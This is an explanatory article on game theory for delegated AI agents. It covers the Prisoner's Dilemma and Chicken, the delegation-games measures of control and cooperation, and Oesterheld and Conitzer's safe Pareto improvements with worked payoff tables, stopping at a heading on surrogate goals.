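# Safe Pareto Improvements and AI Mediators: Can Delegated Agents Cooperate More Without Their Principals Losing Control?

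## Why can faithful agents still fail their principals?

When several parties send AI agents to deal with one another, each agent may serve its principal well, and the parties may still end up in a conflict that hurts all of them. An agent's principal is the party it acts for, which may be a person, a firm or a state. Safe Pareto improvements and AI mediators are two proposed remedies from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others do. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in the agents' instructions that leaves every party at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. A mediator is a third system that the parties may allow to make their moves for them.

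Delegated bargaining already happens on a small scale. For *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic ran a one-week marketplace of classified ads for employees of its San Francisco office, to see how AI agents would do when representing both parties to a sale. In *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Loupia (2026) reported in October that the company was consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

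*Loyal Agents* (2026) defines a loyal agent as one that keeps outsiders from inferring its principal's private information and bases its decisions on authorised evidence, regardless of any content outsiders plant. An agent can meet both conditions and still get a bad result for its principal, because the problem may lie in the game rather than in the agent.

### Two games

In game theory, a game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. A two-player game can be written as a table. One player picks a row while the other picks a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first, then the column player's. Payoffs measure whatever each player cares about, which need not be money.

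The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, use, a player who defects gains 1 and a player who cooperates gives 3 to the other:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The row player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the column player does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. An action strictly dominates another when it gives a higher payoff against everything the opponent might do. Defection strictly dominates cooperation for both players here, so two competent players who care only about their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of actions from which no player gains by changing only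 its own action.

Both players would prefer 3 each. A change that leaves nobody worse off is a Pareto improvement, and it is strict if it makes at least one player better off. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, when no strict Pareto improvement on it exists. The only equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is inefficient, and perfectly faithful agents don't change that, because each serves its principal by defecting.

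Chicken is a problem of another kind. Two drivers race towards each other, and each would like the other to turn aside. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give it these payoffs, as part of a slightly larger table:

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | -9, -9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Neither action dominates, because it is better to Dare if the other driver Swerves (5 rather than 3) and much better to Swerve if the other driver Dares (1 rather than -9). So there are two equilibria in which one driver Dares and the other Swerves, and each driver prefers the one in which the other Swerves. Both outcomes are efficient. Mutual swerving is also efficient, but it is not stable because each driver would gain 2 by switching to Dare alone.

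In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. Suppose the column player Dares with probability p. The row player then expects -9p + 5(1 - p) = 5 - 14p from daring and p + 3(1 - p) = 3 - 2p from swerving. These are equal when p = 1/6, so by symmetry each driver Dares with probability 1/6. Each expects 8/3, for a total of 16/3, whereas every outcome except a crash gives a total of 6. Crashes account for the 2/3 difference, since they happen with probability 1/36 and each lowers the total by 24, from 6 to -18.

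When a game has several equilibria and the players prefer different ones, they face a problem that game theorists call equilibrium selection. Players can fail to settle on one. If each driver is confident that the other will yield, both Dare, and both lose 9. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) call this miscoordination, where each player follows a strategy from an efficient equilibrium, but not from the same one. They see the same structure in negotiations over climate change, nuclear proliferation and military disputes.

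### Promises that depend on other promises

The standard solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma is commitment. A conditional commitment, which binds a party to act in a certain way if the other side has bound itself in a stated way, works better than a simple promise to cooperate, because the other side can respond to a simple promise by defecting and getting 3. Players can make conditional commitments by each submitting a program that reads the other's code before choosing an action. A very short program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and defects otherwise, is then enough.

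If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. The pair of programs is therefore an equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, which researchers call a program equilibrium. No one can exploit the program either, because it never cooperates with a program that defects. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), four separate works describe the program, from McAfee in 1984 to Tennenholtz in 2004.

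Requiring identical code is brittle, however. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that one irrelevant change, such as an added comment, makes two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) had already replaced the test for identical code with one based on what the programs can prove about each other. Those programs can cooperate even when their code differs, and they still never cooperate with a defector. So the obstacle to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mostly practical. If the parties can make binding promises and check them, they know what to promise, because nearly everyone agrees that both would otherwise defect.

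In Chicken that agreement is missing. The matching program "Swerve if your program equals mine, otherwise Dare" still gives 3 to each of two players who use it, and a player who departs from it gets at most 1. But as Sauerberg and Oesterheld summarise the earlier theorems, conditional commitments can stabilise any feasible set of payoffs in which every player gets at least what it could guarantee alone. In this game a player can guarantee 1 by swerving, so every division of the 6 from (5, 1) to (1, 5) qualifies. The players must therefore still settle who yields when they choose which programs to write.

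The parties could toss a coin to decide who Swerves. Each would then expect 3, and they could not crash. Whether this is an improvement depends on what each expects without the coin. A principal who thinks the rival will Swerve with probability q expects 5q - 9(1 - q) = 14q - 9 from Daring, which exceeds 3 when q is above 6/7. A principal that confident will reject the coin toss, and if both are that confident, both will reject it and crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add that the parties have a reason to misstate their beliefs. Claiming to expect victory also means claiming that the other side should give way, so asking the parties what they expect does not settle whether the coin toss is an improvement.

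DiGiovanni and colleagues show that faithful agents can still fail their principals even when they can read each other's code. In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. One principal gets 3 from the first time slot and 1 from the second, the other gets the reverse, and both get 1 from a third slot. If the assistants name different slots, both principals get 0. Suppose each principal believes the other has probably sent a program that insists on its own favourite slot but gives way to a program that never gives way. The best reply is then to send a program that never gives way. Both principals do so, and the meeting does not take place, even though each chose the best program given what they believed.

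### Control and cooperation as separate quantities

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, built a model that keeps these failures apart from the more familiar failure of an agent that does not do what its principal wants. A delegation game has one set of actions and two sets of payoffs, one for the agents who choose the actions and one for the principals who live with the results. Each principal has exactly one agent and takes no action of its own. Control is how far an agent acts as its own principal prefers. Cooperation is how far the agents together reach outcomes that are good for all the principals. Each of the two depends on alignment (whose preferences?) and on capability (how competently pursued?). The authors illustrate the four resulting failures with two self-driving cars that must choose between a motorway and a road along the beach:

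| | Failure of alignment | Failure of capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Control** | The car takes the motorway although its passenger prefers the beach road | The car cannot work out which route is best |
| **Cooperation** | Both cars want the motorway to themselves | The cars plan and communicate too poorly to avoid congestion |

The formula for individual alignment starts from the fact that payoffs have no natural zero and no natural unit: doubling all of a player's payoffs, or adding 10 to each, leaves its preferences as they were. So the model first shifts each list of payoffs by a typical value, such as the average, and divides the result by its length. It then compares the two lists:

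individual alignment = 1 - ½ · m(û - u)

Here û is the principal's list after this treatment, u is the agent's, and m measures length (it is a strictly convex norm, such as Euclidean distance). The score is 1 when the principal and agent have the same preferences and 0 when their preferences are exactly opposed.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, for example, the row principal's payoffs are 3, 0, 4 and 1. An agent that puts a weight of 3/4 on its principal's payoff and 1/4 on the rival's has payoffs of 3, 1, 3 and 1. Subtracting the average from each list gives 1, -2, 2 and -1 for the principal and 1, -1, 1 and -1 for the agent. Dividing each of these lists by its Euclidean length leaves them about 0.32 apart, which gives an alignment score of 0.84.

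Individual capability measures how good an agent's reply is to what the others are doing, on a scale from its worst possible reply (0) to its best (1). Collective alignment compares every agent with an imaginary one whose only aim is the group's total welfare, and it reaches 1 only when all the agents want the same thing. Collective capability measures how much of the gap between welfare in the worst equilibrium and the best achievable welfare the agents jointly close. The definition deliberately doesn't specify how they do this, which could be through commitments, communication, norms or institutions.

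Sourbut and colleagues prove that these four measures can vary independently, meaning that any combination of their values occurs in some delegation game. High control therefore neither guarantees nor rules out high cooperation.

The paper also proves that principals can lose nearly the full range of payoffs even when they control their agents perfectly. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs between 0 and 1, the principals average x/2 under mutual defection and 1 - x/2 in the best outcome. Each agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and plays a best response to the other, and the only equilibrium is mutual defection. The principals therefore lose 1 - x of the payoff range, and x can be arbitrarily small. In the table with payoffs from 0 to 4, the same calculation gives a loss of one half. Near-total loss can also occur when agents have very similar aims, as in the Traveller's Dilemma,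 where two players each name a sum and the lower bidder earns a small bonus. The paper obtains this result even as collective alignment approaches 1.

The paper's main result, Theorem 1, bounds how far the principals' average welfare can fall below the best achievable level. The bound is the sum of three parts. The first grows as agents' preferences diverge from those of their principals, and it gives the most weight to principals with the strongest preferences. The second reflects the agents' own performance, converted into the principals' units. It adds the worst-case damage from individual mistakes to the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best outcome that the agents fail to close. The third applies when the agents' payoffs exaggerate one principal's stakes relative to another's. It is zero when the conversion rate is the same for every principal-agent pair or when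 all the agents have identical preferences.

When the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma above are faithful and competent, the bound on the shortfall simplifies to 2 × (1 - collective capability), where 2 is the gap between the best average payoff of 3 and the equilibrium average of 1. Better control cannot reduce this shortfall, since control is already perfect.

Chicken fits the scheme less well. Its worst equilibrium is the mixed one, with an average payoff of 8/3, so the same term allows for a loss of at most 1/3. A crash leaves each principal 12 worse off than mutual swerving. In the model, the rest of that loss can only count as individual incapacity, because Dare is the worst reply to Dare. Yet each agent may have chosen sensibly, given what it believed about the other. The bound is a sound guide when agents know how the others will play and are stuck with bad incentives, but it is of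 little use when they guess wrongly, which is the central problem in equilibrium selection.

The authors checked the general pattern on randomly generated games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average welfare rose as each measure increased with the other three held at 0.9. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the authors attribute to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games.

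### What cooperation usually costs the principal

More cooperation does not always require a principal to accept less control, though people often suppose it does. In the model's terms, the independence result shows that collective alignment or collective capability can rise without a fall in individual alignment or individual capability. But this is a result about definitions, and it does not supply a mechanism that gets two faithful agents to stop defecting or daring. The most obvious mechanisms do take something from the principal.

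One approach is to build agents that give some weight to their rivals' interests. Willis and colleagues calculated that in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperation becomes the better choice once each agent gives less than 3/4 weight to its own reward and more than 1/4 to the other's. The agent with the alignment score of 0.84 is exactly at that threshold. The threshold is 2/3 in their version of Chicken and 1/2 with the payoffs used here. Against a driver who Swerves, an agent that keeps a share s of its own reward gets 3 from swerving and 1 + 4s from daring, so it stops preferring to Dare only when s falls to 1/2. By then it values the rival's payoff as much as its principal's, so it is indifferent between its principal getting 5 while the rival gets 1 and the reverse. Its alignment score is still 0.87, because the score depends mostly on the crash, which agent and principal agree about.

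The required weight tends to grow with the number of players. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained agents in games with many steps. In a seven-player game about harvesting apples, the agents' average total reward was 295 when each kept 33% of its own reward and 540 when each kept 29%.

Willis and colleagues propose a contract rather than softer agents. The parties actually hand over a share of their rewards, so an agent can remain entirely loyal to what its principal will receive. The contract requires a currency that all parties value equally and some way to enforce the deal. In Chicken, it faces the same objection as the coin, because a principal who expects to win 5 has no reason to sign away half of it.

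Another option is a central decision-maker that picks everyone's action to maximise the principals' total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it would choose mutual cooperation, and both principals would be content, though neither would still have an agent of its own. In Chicken, three of the four outcomes have a total of 6, so the decision-maker has no reason to prefer the one that gives a particular principal 5 over the one that gives that principal 1. Sourbut and colleagues find a related problem even for agents that are perfect on both control and capability. Such agents reach an outcome that is efficient for the principals, but it need not have the highest total, because the agents' payoffs may count one principal's gains more heavily than another's.

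The last familiar route is a fixed concession, in which a principal tells its agent always to Swerve. This prevents a crash, but once the rival knows about it, the rival's best reply is to Dare, and the conceding principal gets a payoff of 1 every time. Agreeing in advance that both agents will Swerve is fairer, but a principal who expects to win will refuse that as well.

Principals would accept an arrangement that made a failed negotiation less harmful and left their agents free to bargain as hard as before, whether they were sure of winning or afraid of losing. Can anyone design such an arrangement, or does every gain in cooperation require some principal to give up control?

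## What is a safe Pareto improvement?

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows how, in some games, principals can leave all the bargaining to their agents and still lose less when bargaining fails. The principals change which actions their agents may choose and which payoffs they pursue. The change is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if it leaves no principal worse off, no matter how the agents would have bargained without the change.

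### The Demand Game

Oesterheld and Conitzer explain the idea with a story about two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. Geologists have found oil in the desert between them. Each country can demand the desert or refrain, and it can raise an army or not, which gives it four possible actions. Aliceland chooses the row and Bobbesia the column:

| | Demand, armed | Refrain, armed | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
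|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, armed** | -3, -3 | 2, 0 | 5, -5 | 5, -5 |
| **Refrain, armed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, -5 | 5, -5 |
| **Demand, unarmed** | -5, 5 | -5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | -5, 5 | -5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries make armed demands for the desert, they go to war and each gets -3. If both send only their leaders to demand it, they have a dispute but no war, and each gets 1. An armed country can always invade an unarmed one, in which case the invader gets 5 and the other country gets -5.

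Each armed action strictly dominates both unarmed actions, so neither country would disarm alone. That leaves the four outcomes in the top left corner, which form a game of Chicken.

The two parliaments hand the decision to expert commissions, which are the agents here. By default, each parliament tells its commission to do whatever is best for the country. It trusts the commission's judgement more than its own and does not know what the commission will decide. Even brilliant commissions may fail to settle on the same equilibrium. In the equilibrium where both randomise, for example, each makes an armed demand with probability 1/4, so war breaks out one time in 16 and each country expects a payoff of 3/4.

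The parliaments can do better by changing the instructions. Each tells its commission to choose only between the two unarmed actions, and to act as if the payoffs were these:

| | Demand, unarmed | Refrain, unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand, unarmed** | -3, -3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, unarmed** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The commissions' payoffs differ from the real ones in only one cell. If both commissions make unarmed demands, each country really gets 1, but the commissions must treat that outcome as being as bad as war. They therefore face the same payoffs as in the armed game of Chicken and have the same reasons to insist or give way. If Aliceland's commission would have won the desert with an army behind it, it now wins the desert without one, and the payoffs are still 2 and 0. If the commissions would have gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands, and each country gets 1 instead of -3.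 In the randomising equilibrium, each country's expected payoff rises from 3/4 to 1. The parliaments can agree without that estimate, because each country gains 4 whenever there would have been a war and loses nothing otherwise.

The parliaments must change the commissions' payoffs as well as ban armies. Under the real payoffs, an unarmed demand earns 1 against another demand, where refraining would earn 0, and 2 against a country that refrains, where refraining would earn 1. Demanding would strictly dominate refraining, so both commissions would demand and each country would get 1. This would prevent war, but a country that would have won the desert would get 1 instead of 2, so a confident parliament would refuse the ban, just as a confident driver refuses the coin toss. If the commissions instead act as if a clash were terrible, a side that would have yielded to the threat of war still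 yields.

It also makes each commission less aligned with its own parliament. A commission with these instructions scores only about 0.44 on Sourbut and colleagues' measure of individual alignment over the four unarmed outcomes, entirely because of the value it must give to a clash. So a principal can gain by giving its agent preferences that differ from its own, if the other principal does the same.

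### The definition, and why it asks for certainty

Let Γ be the original game and u the principals' real payoffs. New instructions create another game, Γˢ, in which each agent has some or all of its original actions and possibly different payoffs to pursue. Write Π(Γ) for the outcome that the agents reach if their principals simply tell them to play Γ, and Π(Γˢ) for the outcome they reach under the new instructions. Then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if

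u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every principal, with certainty.

It is a strict SPI if, in addition, at least one principal has a positive probability of doing better. Both sides of the inequality use the real payoffs. The invented payoffs affect the outcome only by changing what the agents do.

If the parliaments knew how likely war was, they would not need a guaranteed improvement. They could work out what each country expects by default and agree on a lottery over peaceful outcomes that gives both more on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that principals cannot do this. A principal delegates because it is unable or unwilling to analyse the game itself, and game theorists have no agreed procedure for choosing among several equilibria. The principals therefore face what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty, where the odds are unknown, rather than risk, where they are known. Each may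 have several theories about how the agents think, with no way of weighting them. It can still prefer an SPI to the default, because the SPI is at least as good under every theory and better under some.

Oesterheld and Conitzer say they chose a symmetric game, the Demand Game, only for simplicity. One might argue that its symmetry should lead the parliaments to expect its one symmetric equilibrium, with a payoff of 3/4 each. But most games are not symmetric, and many have no equilibrium that stands out.

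Certainty has a price, though, which they illustrate with another game. Two players each choose a, b or c. Action c is strictly dominated, and the rest is a form of Chicken:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | -5, -5 | 4, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |

If both chose c, each would get 3. Suppose that by default the agents always reach one of the two outcomes worth 4 to one side and 0 to the other, and that each is equally likely. Each principal then expects 2, so an ordinary agreement to play c would give each of them 1 more on average. No SPI can improve on the default, because (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both already efficient, and any change that is sure to hurt nobody must leave the winner with 4 and the loser with 0. Insisting on safety therefore makes sense only for principals who do not trust such averages or cannot agree on them.

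DiGiovanni and colleagues later defined SPIs more broadly, as any transformation of the players' strategies that necessarily leaves all of them better off. This definition also works for players who hold probabilistic beliefs.

### Two assumptions about how agents play

Nobody can observe both Π(Γ) and Π(Γˢ), because the agents play only one of the two games. To call Γˢ safe, a principal must therefore believe something about how play in one game relates to play in the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a relation an outcome correspondence. They write Γ ~Φ Γ′, where Φ is a rule that assigns to each outcome of Γ a set of outcomes of Γ′, to mean that

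Π(Γ′) ∈ Φ(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

If the agents would reach outcome a in Γ, then in Γ′ they reach one of the outcomes in Φ(a). Φ(a) may contain a single outcome, which makes the claim precise, or every outcome of Γ′, which makes it uninformative. If Φ(a) is empty, the agents never reach a. Correspondences can be reversed and chained. If one links Γ to Γ′ and another links Γ′ to Γ″, together they link Γ to Γ″.

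Their central theorem is that Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if and only if some correspondence from Γ to Γˢ sends every outcome only to outcomes that are at least as good for all the principals. The "if" direction follows from the definitions. For the "only if" direction, suppose that Γˢ is an SPI, and let Φ(a) be the set of all outcomes in Γˢ that are at least as good as a for every principal. If the outcome of Γ is a, the outcome of Γˢ is certain to be no worse for anyone, so it lies in Φ(a). The theorem does not identify which correspondences hold, but it shows that every argument for an SPI rests, explicitly or implicitly, on a claim about how agents' behaviour carries over from one game to another.

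Oesterheld and Conitzer make two such claims. The dominance assumption is that agents never play strictly dominated actions, and that deleting such an action from a game does not change how they play the rest. Repeated use of it allows step-by-step elimination, since deleting one action may cause another to become dominated. The isomorphism assumption is that agents play isomorphic games isomorphically, once nobody has a strictly dominated action left. Two games are isomorphic if one can be turned into the other by relabelling each player's actions and changing the scale and zero point of each player's payoffs. Formally, the relabelling Φ must satisfy

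uᵢ(a) = λᵢ · u′ᵢ(Φ(a)) + cᵢ

for every outcome a and every player i, with each λᵢ greater than zero. In the conference version, Oesterheld and Conitzer required the payoffs to match exactly, but they called the more general assumption extremely plausible and adopted it later.

Dominance alone shows that restricting both agents to cooperation is an SPI in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since both are certain to defect by default. The argument for the Demand Game also needs isomorphism. Dominance implies that the commissions play the Demand Game as they would play the smaller game containing only its armed actions. Isomorphism implies that they play this smaller game as they would play the game in their new instructions, with each armed action matched to its unarmed counterpart. Together, these steps give a correspondence from the Demand Game to the new game. Three of the four outcomes keep the same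 real payoffs, and a clash worth 1 to each country replaces war.

The two assumptions are at least consistent with each other. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine that each agent owns a book with one page for every kind of game that has no dominated actions, and that each page lists an action. Faced with a game, the agent deletes the dominated actions, finds the matching page, translates the labels and plays the action listed there. Such agents satisfy both assumptions even if their books differ or list actions that lead to war, so the assumptions do not require the agents to be good at coordinating.

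Later papers, including *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), keep the same assumptions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) build them into the definition. One game is an SPI on another if the two are isomorphic after dominated actions are removed, and the isomorphism maps each outcome of the original game to one that is at least as good for every player and, in at least one case, strictly better for at least one player. Anyone can check this from the payoff tables alone. However, "safe" then describes the tables, and it describes the agents only if they play as the assumptions predict.

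### When might agents treat a relabelled game differently?

Labels influence how people play games. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced focal points, options that people use to coordinate because they stand out for reasons the payoffs do not capture. If one label stands out in the original game and another in the new one, players may settle on different outcomes even though the payoffs match. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a game's description should include any context that affects play. The isomorphism assumption would then either not apply or require the principals to carry the context over with the actions.

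This reply protects the assumption by narrowing it. A war and a diplomatic dispute differ in almost every respect except the numbers in the instructions, and the commissioners know that nobody dies in the dispute. If that makes them bolder, the safety guarantee fails. Suppose Bobbesia's commission would have yielded to an armed demand but does not yield to an unarmed one. Aliceland then gets 1 instead of 2, or 0 if the commissions swap roles altogether. The principal that would have won therefore has the most to lose if the assumption fails, and it is also the hardest to persuade to accept any compromise.

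How much this matters depends on the agent. Software that receives only a table of payoffs has no story to react to, but people do, and so does any system that reads a description of the situation. It also depends on whether the agent adopts the payoffs it is given. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a parliament could pay its commissioners according to the invented table, so that they lose as much pay from a clash as they would from a war. This works if the commissioners care only about their pay. The journal version of the paper explicitly assumes that agents have no conflicting interests of their own.

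A narrower difficulty comes from games with internal symmetries. Rock-Paper-Scissors is isomorphic to itself if Rock becomes Paper, Paper becomes Scissors and Scissors becomes Rock. If agents had to respect every isomorphism, those who play Rock would have to play Paper in the same game. The assumption therefore requires only that play follows some isomorphism between the two games. It doesn't matter which one, because all isomorphisms between two games change the payoffs in the same way, so if one improves the outcome for everyone, they all do.

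The dominance assumption is more familiar, and game theorists have rarely questioned it for one-shot games without further commitments. It becomes implausible if the agents meet repeatedly or can make binding promises. Two commissions that could sign a disarmament treaty might well choose unarmed actions by default, so the parliaments could no longer ignore those parts of the table.

The assumption is also hard to extend to weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. In some games, deleting these actions in different orders leaves different single outcomes. The extended assumption would then imply that the agents are certain to reach two incompatible outcomes. Strict dominance avoids this contradiction because the order of deletion makes no difference.

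Sometimes the two assumptions are too weak to prove an improvement that seems obvious. If Aliceland had a second kind of armed demand, with the same effects as the first against an armed neighbour and slightly different effects against an unarmed one, neither version would strictly dominate the other. Aliceland would then have three armed actions, which could not be matched one-to-one with its two unarmed actions. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in the journal version that the usual SPI can't be proved in this case, although a further assumption about duplicate actions would restore the proof.

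### Why each instruction depends on the other

If Aliceland disarmed its commission unconditionally, Bobbesia could tell its own commission to arm, and the payoffs would be -5 for Aliceland and 5 for Bobbesia. Each parliament therefore has to make a conditional commitment. In the Demand Game, it could instruct its commission to play the unarmed game with the invented payoffs if the other side's instruction is the same, and to make an armed demand otherwise.

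Neither parliament gains by departing from this pair of instructions. A country that submits anything else faces an armed demand, and its best reply is to arm and refrain, which gives it 0. A country that keeps to the instruction gets 0, 1 or 2, depending on how the commissions play. The two instructions are therefore a program equilibrium, like the matching programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Unlike those programs, they include the command "play this game", which a parliament can issue without knowing how its commission will carry it out.

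Oesterheld and Conitzer prove more generally that every SPI can be the result of a program equilibrium, provided that default play gives each principal, on average, at least its minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold it when it responds as well as it can. In their proof, each program checks whether all the others are identical to it. If they are, it plays the SPI. If one player has submitted a different program, the others hold that player to its minimax payoff. An SPI gives each principal at least what it gets by default, so nobody gains by submitting a different program. Comparing code also avoids an endless loop in which each program runs the other to find out whether it would play the SPI.

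This result shows that an SPI can be stable once the parties have chosen it. It doesn't give them a reason to choose the SPI, because many other arrangements are also program equilibria. A contract that takes effect only when everyone has signed would keep the SPI stable just as well. Either way, the parties must be able to see and enforce each other's instructions.

The ability to make binding commitments can also do harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay, both may lock in the demand, for a total of 120%. The Center treats SPIs as a type of conditional commitment that helps the parties cooperate.

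Changing an agent's preferences can itself serve as a conditional commitment, which differs from an SPI. The economist Amartya Sen and the sociologist Werner Raub considered principals in a Prisoner's Dilemma who tell their agents to prefer cooperation if and only if the other agent cooperates. If both principals do this, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium that both agents prefer to mutual defection. If only one does, both agents still defect, so nobody can exploit that principal. The new preferences make the promise binding in this scheme, whereas in the Demand Game a separate mechanism does that and the new preferences keep the bargaining as it was. Sen and Raub's scheme also requires the principals to know what would happen by default.

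### When only one side can commit

Sometimes one principal can bring about an SPI alone. In the simplest case, player 1 chooses between stealing a shared resource and refraining, while player 2 chooses between controlling access to it and leaving access free:

| | Control | Free access |
|---|---|---|
| **Steal** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Stealing strictly dominates refraining for player 1, so player 2 expects theft and controls access. The payoffs are then 1 and 2. If player 1 visibly binds its agent to refrain, player 2's best reply is to allow free access, and both get 4. Game theorists have long understood this kind of commitment, and it raises no problem of equilibrium selection.

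Oesterheld and Conitzer then add such a problem, in what they call the Complicated Temptation Game. Each player sends a robot, and each robot must also choose between two projects. The robots do better if they work on the same project, but the players disagree about which one:

| | Control, Project 1 | Control, Project 2 | Free access, Project 1 | Free access, Project 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steal, Project 1** | 2, 4 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
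| **Steal, Project 2** | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **Refrain, Project 1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 5 | 3, 2 |
| **Refrain, Project 2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |

By default, robot 1 steals and robot 2 controls access, for the same reasons as before, so play stays in the top left corner. There, player 1 prefers that both robots choose Project 2, and player 2 prefers that both choose Project 1. If robot 1 were unable to steal, robot 2 would leave access free, and play would move to the bottom right corner, where every payoff is higher than the corresponding one in the top left.

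The ban on stealing is not yet safe because it also changes robot 1's incentives. In the top left corner, player 1 gains 1 if robot 1 matches the other robot on Project 1 rather than not matching, and 3 if it does so on Project 2. In the bottom right corner, the gains are 1 and 2. The two corners are therefore not isomorphic, and the robots might choose a different project than they would have by default. Player 1 would get 3 instead of 4 if they switched from Project 2 to Project 1, as would player 2 if they switched the other way.

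Player 1 can remove this risk by giving its robot the old payoffs along with the ban. For the four outcomes in the bottom right corner, robot 1 must act as if player 1's payoffs were 2, 1, 1 and 4, as they were in the top left. Player 2's payoffs in the bottom right are 5, 2, 2 and 3, each 1 higher than in the top left, so robot 2 needs no new instructions. The two corners are now isomorphic, and both players gain whichever pair of projects the robots would have chosen, though only player 1 has had to bind its agent. A surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats towards something the principal does not mind losing, can also be a one-sided change.

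If only player 1 can commit, it may have a reason to disregard player 2's interests. It could bind its robot to refrain and work on Project 2. Player 2's best reply would be free access and Project 2. Player 1 would then get 5, its best result in that corner of the payoff table, and player 2 would get 3, less than the 4 it might have had by default.

In the journal version, Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the other player may not make its best reply. They point to the Ultimatum Game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and another accepts the proposal or leaves both with nothing. Standard theory predicts that the second person will accept almost any offer, but in experiments people often end up with an equal split. Emotions may commit people to punishing unfairness, or people may want a reputation for resisting coercion, but they benefit from a reputation for accepting SPIs.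 The argument is sound, but it makes the appeal of a one-sided SPI depend on player 1 expecting resistance. Against an opponent that always makes its best reply, player 1 does better by taking the 5.

### How hard is it to find one?

Oesterheld and Conitzer also studied how much computation principals need to find an SPI. They show that deciding whether a game has any non-trivial SPI provable from the two assumptions is NP-complete, even for two players. The same is true for strict and for one-sided SPIs. Proposed solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

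Deleting the dominated actions is quick. The hard part of finding a safe Pareto improvement is matching each remaining action with an action in the original game so that every outcome is matched with one that is at least as good for everyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this is hard by encoding in payoff tables the NP-complete problem of deciding whether one network contains a copy of another. The running time of their method grows as mˡ, where m is the players' total number of actions in the original game and l is the number left after deletion, so small games are manageable. In the Demand Game, each country has 12 ways to match its two armed actions with two different actions out of four, which makes 144 combinations. Only two of these leave nobody worse off, one that changes nothing and one that produces the disarmed game.

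These results apply to games written out as full tables. Most real negotiations would need a more compact description, and Oesterheld and Conitzer suspect that the problem is even harder for games described that way.

Checking a given set of games for safe improvements can be easier than searching for a new game. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers someone who must choose which of several games other people will play, such as a friend of both players or the designer of an auction. If any kind of assumption about outcome correspondence is allowed, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. The chooser has to show that the improvement holds in every pattern of play that the assumptions allow, and simple rules such as chaining can miss improvements that follow from those assumptions. But most natural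 assumptions, including dominance and isomorphism, share a mathematical property that makes the simple rules sufficient, so the chooser can find the safe improvements in the set efficiently.

The search for new SPIs also becomes easy if the principals can construct new outcomes. In the example so far, the original game happened to contain a harmless copy of the armed conflict. The principals could instead have the agents play a token game, in which actions have no effect of their own, and agree in advance how to translate each result into real actions or a lottery over them. The commissions could then play the armed game of Chicken with tokens, and if both made demands, both countries would really refrain. The principals no longer have to match whole sets of actions. They need only ask, for each outcome that the agents might reach by default, whether some lottery over the original outcomes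 would be better for someone and worse for nobody. They can answer each question in polynomial time using linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. A strict SPI exists if the answer is yes for at least one of these outcomes.

This requires more of the agents, who must first choose and reveal their tokens and then carry out a joint plan. It can also destroy what they are competing for. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the winner of a real game of Chicken earns admiration by accepting a grave risk, so a driver who dares only with a token would earn none. Being able to construct outcomes may also make many SPIs available, and principals who prefer different ones then face a new bargaining problem, known as the SPI selection problem.

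## How does a surrogate goal deflect a threat, and can a language model be given one?

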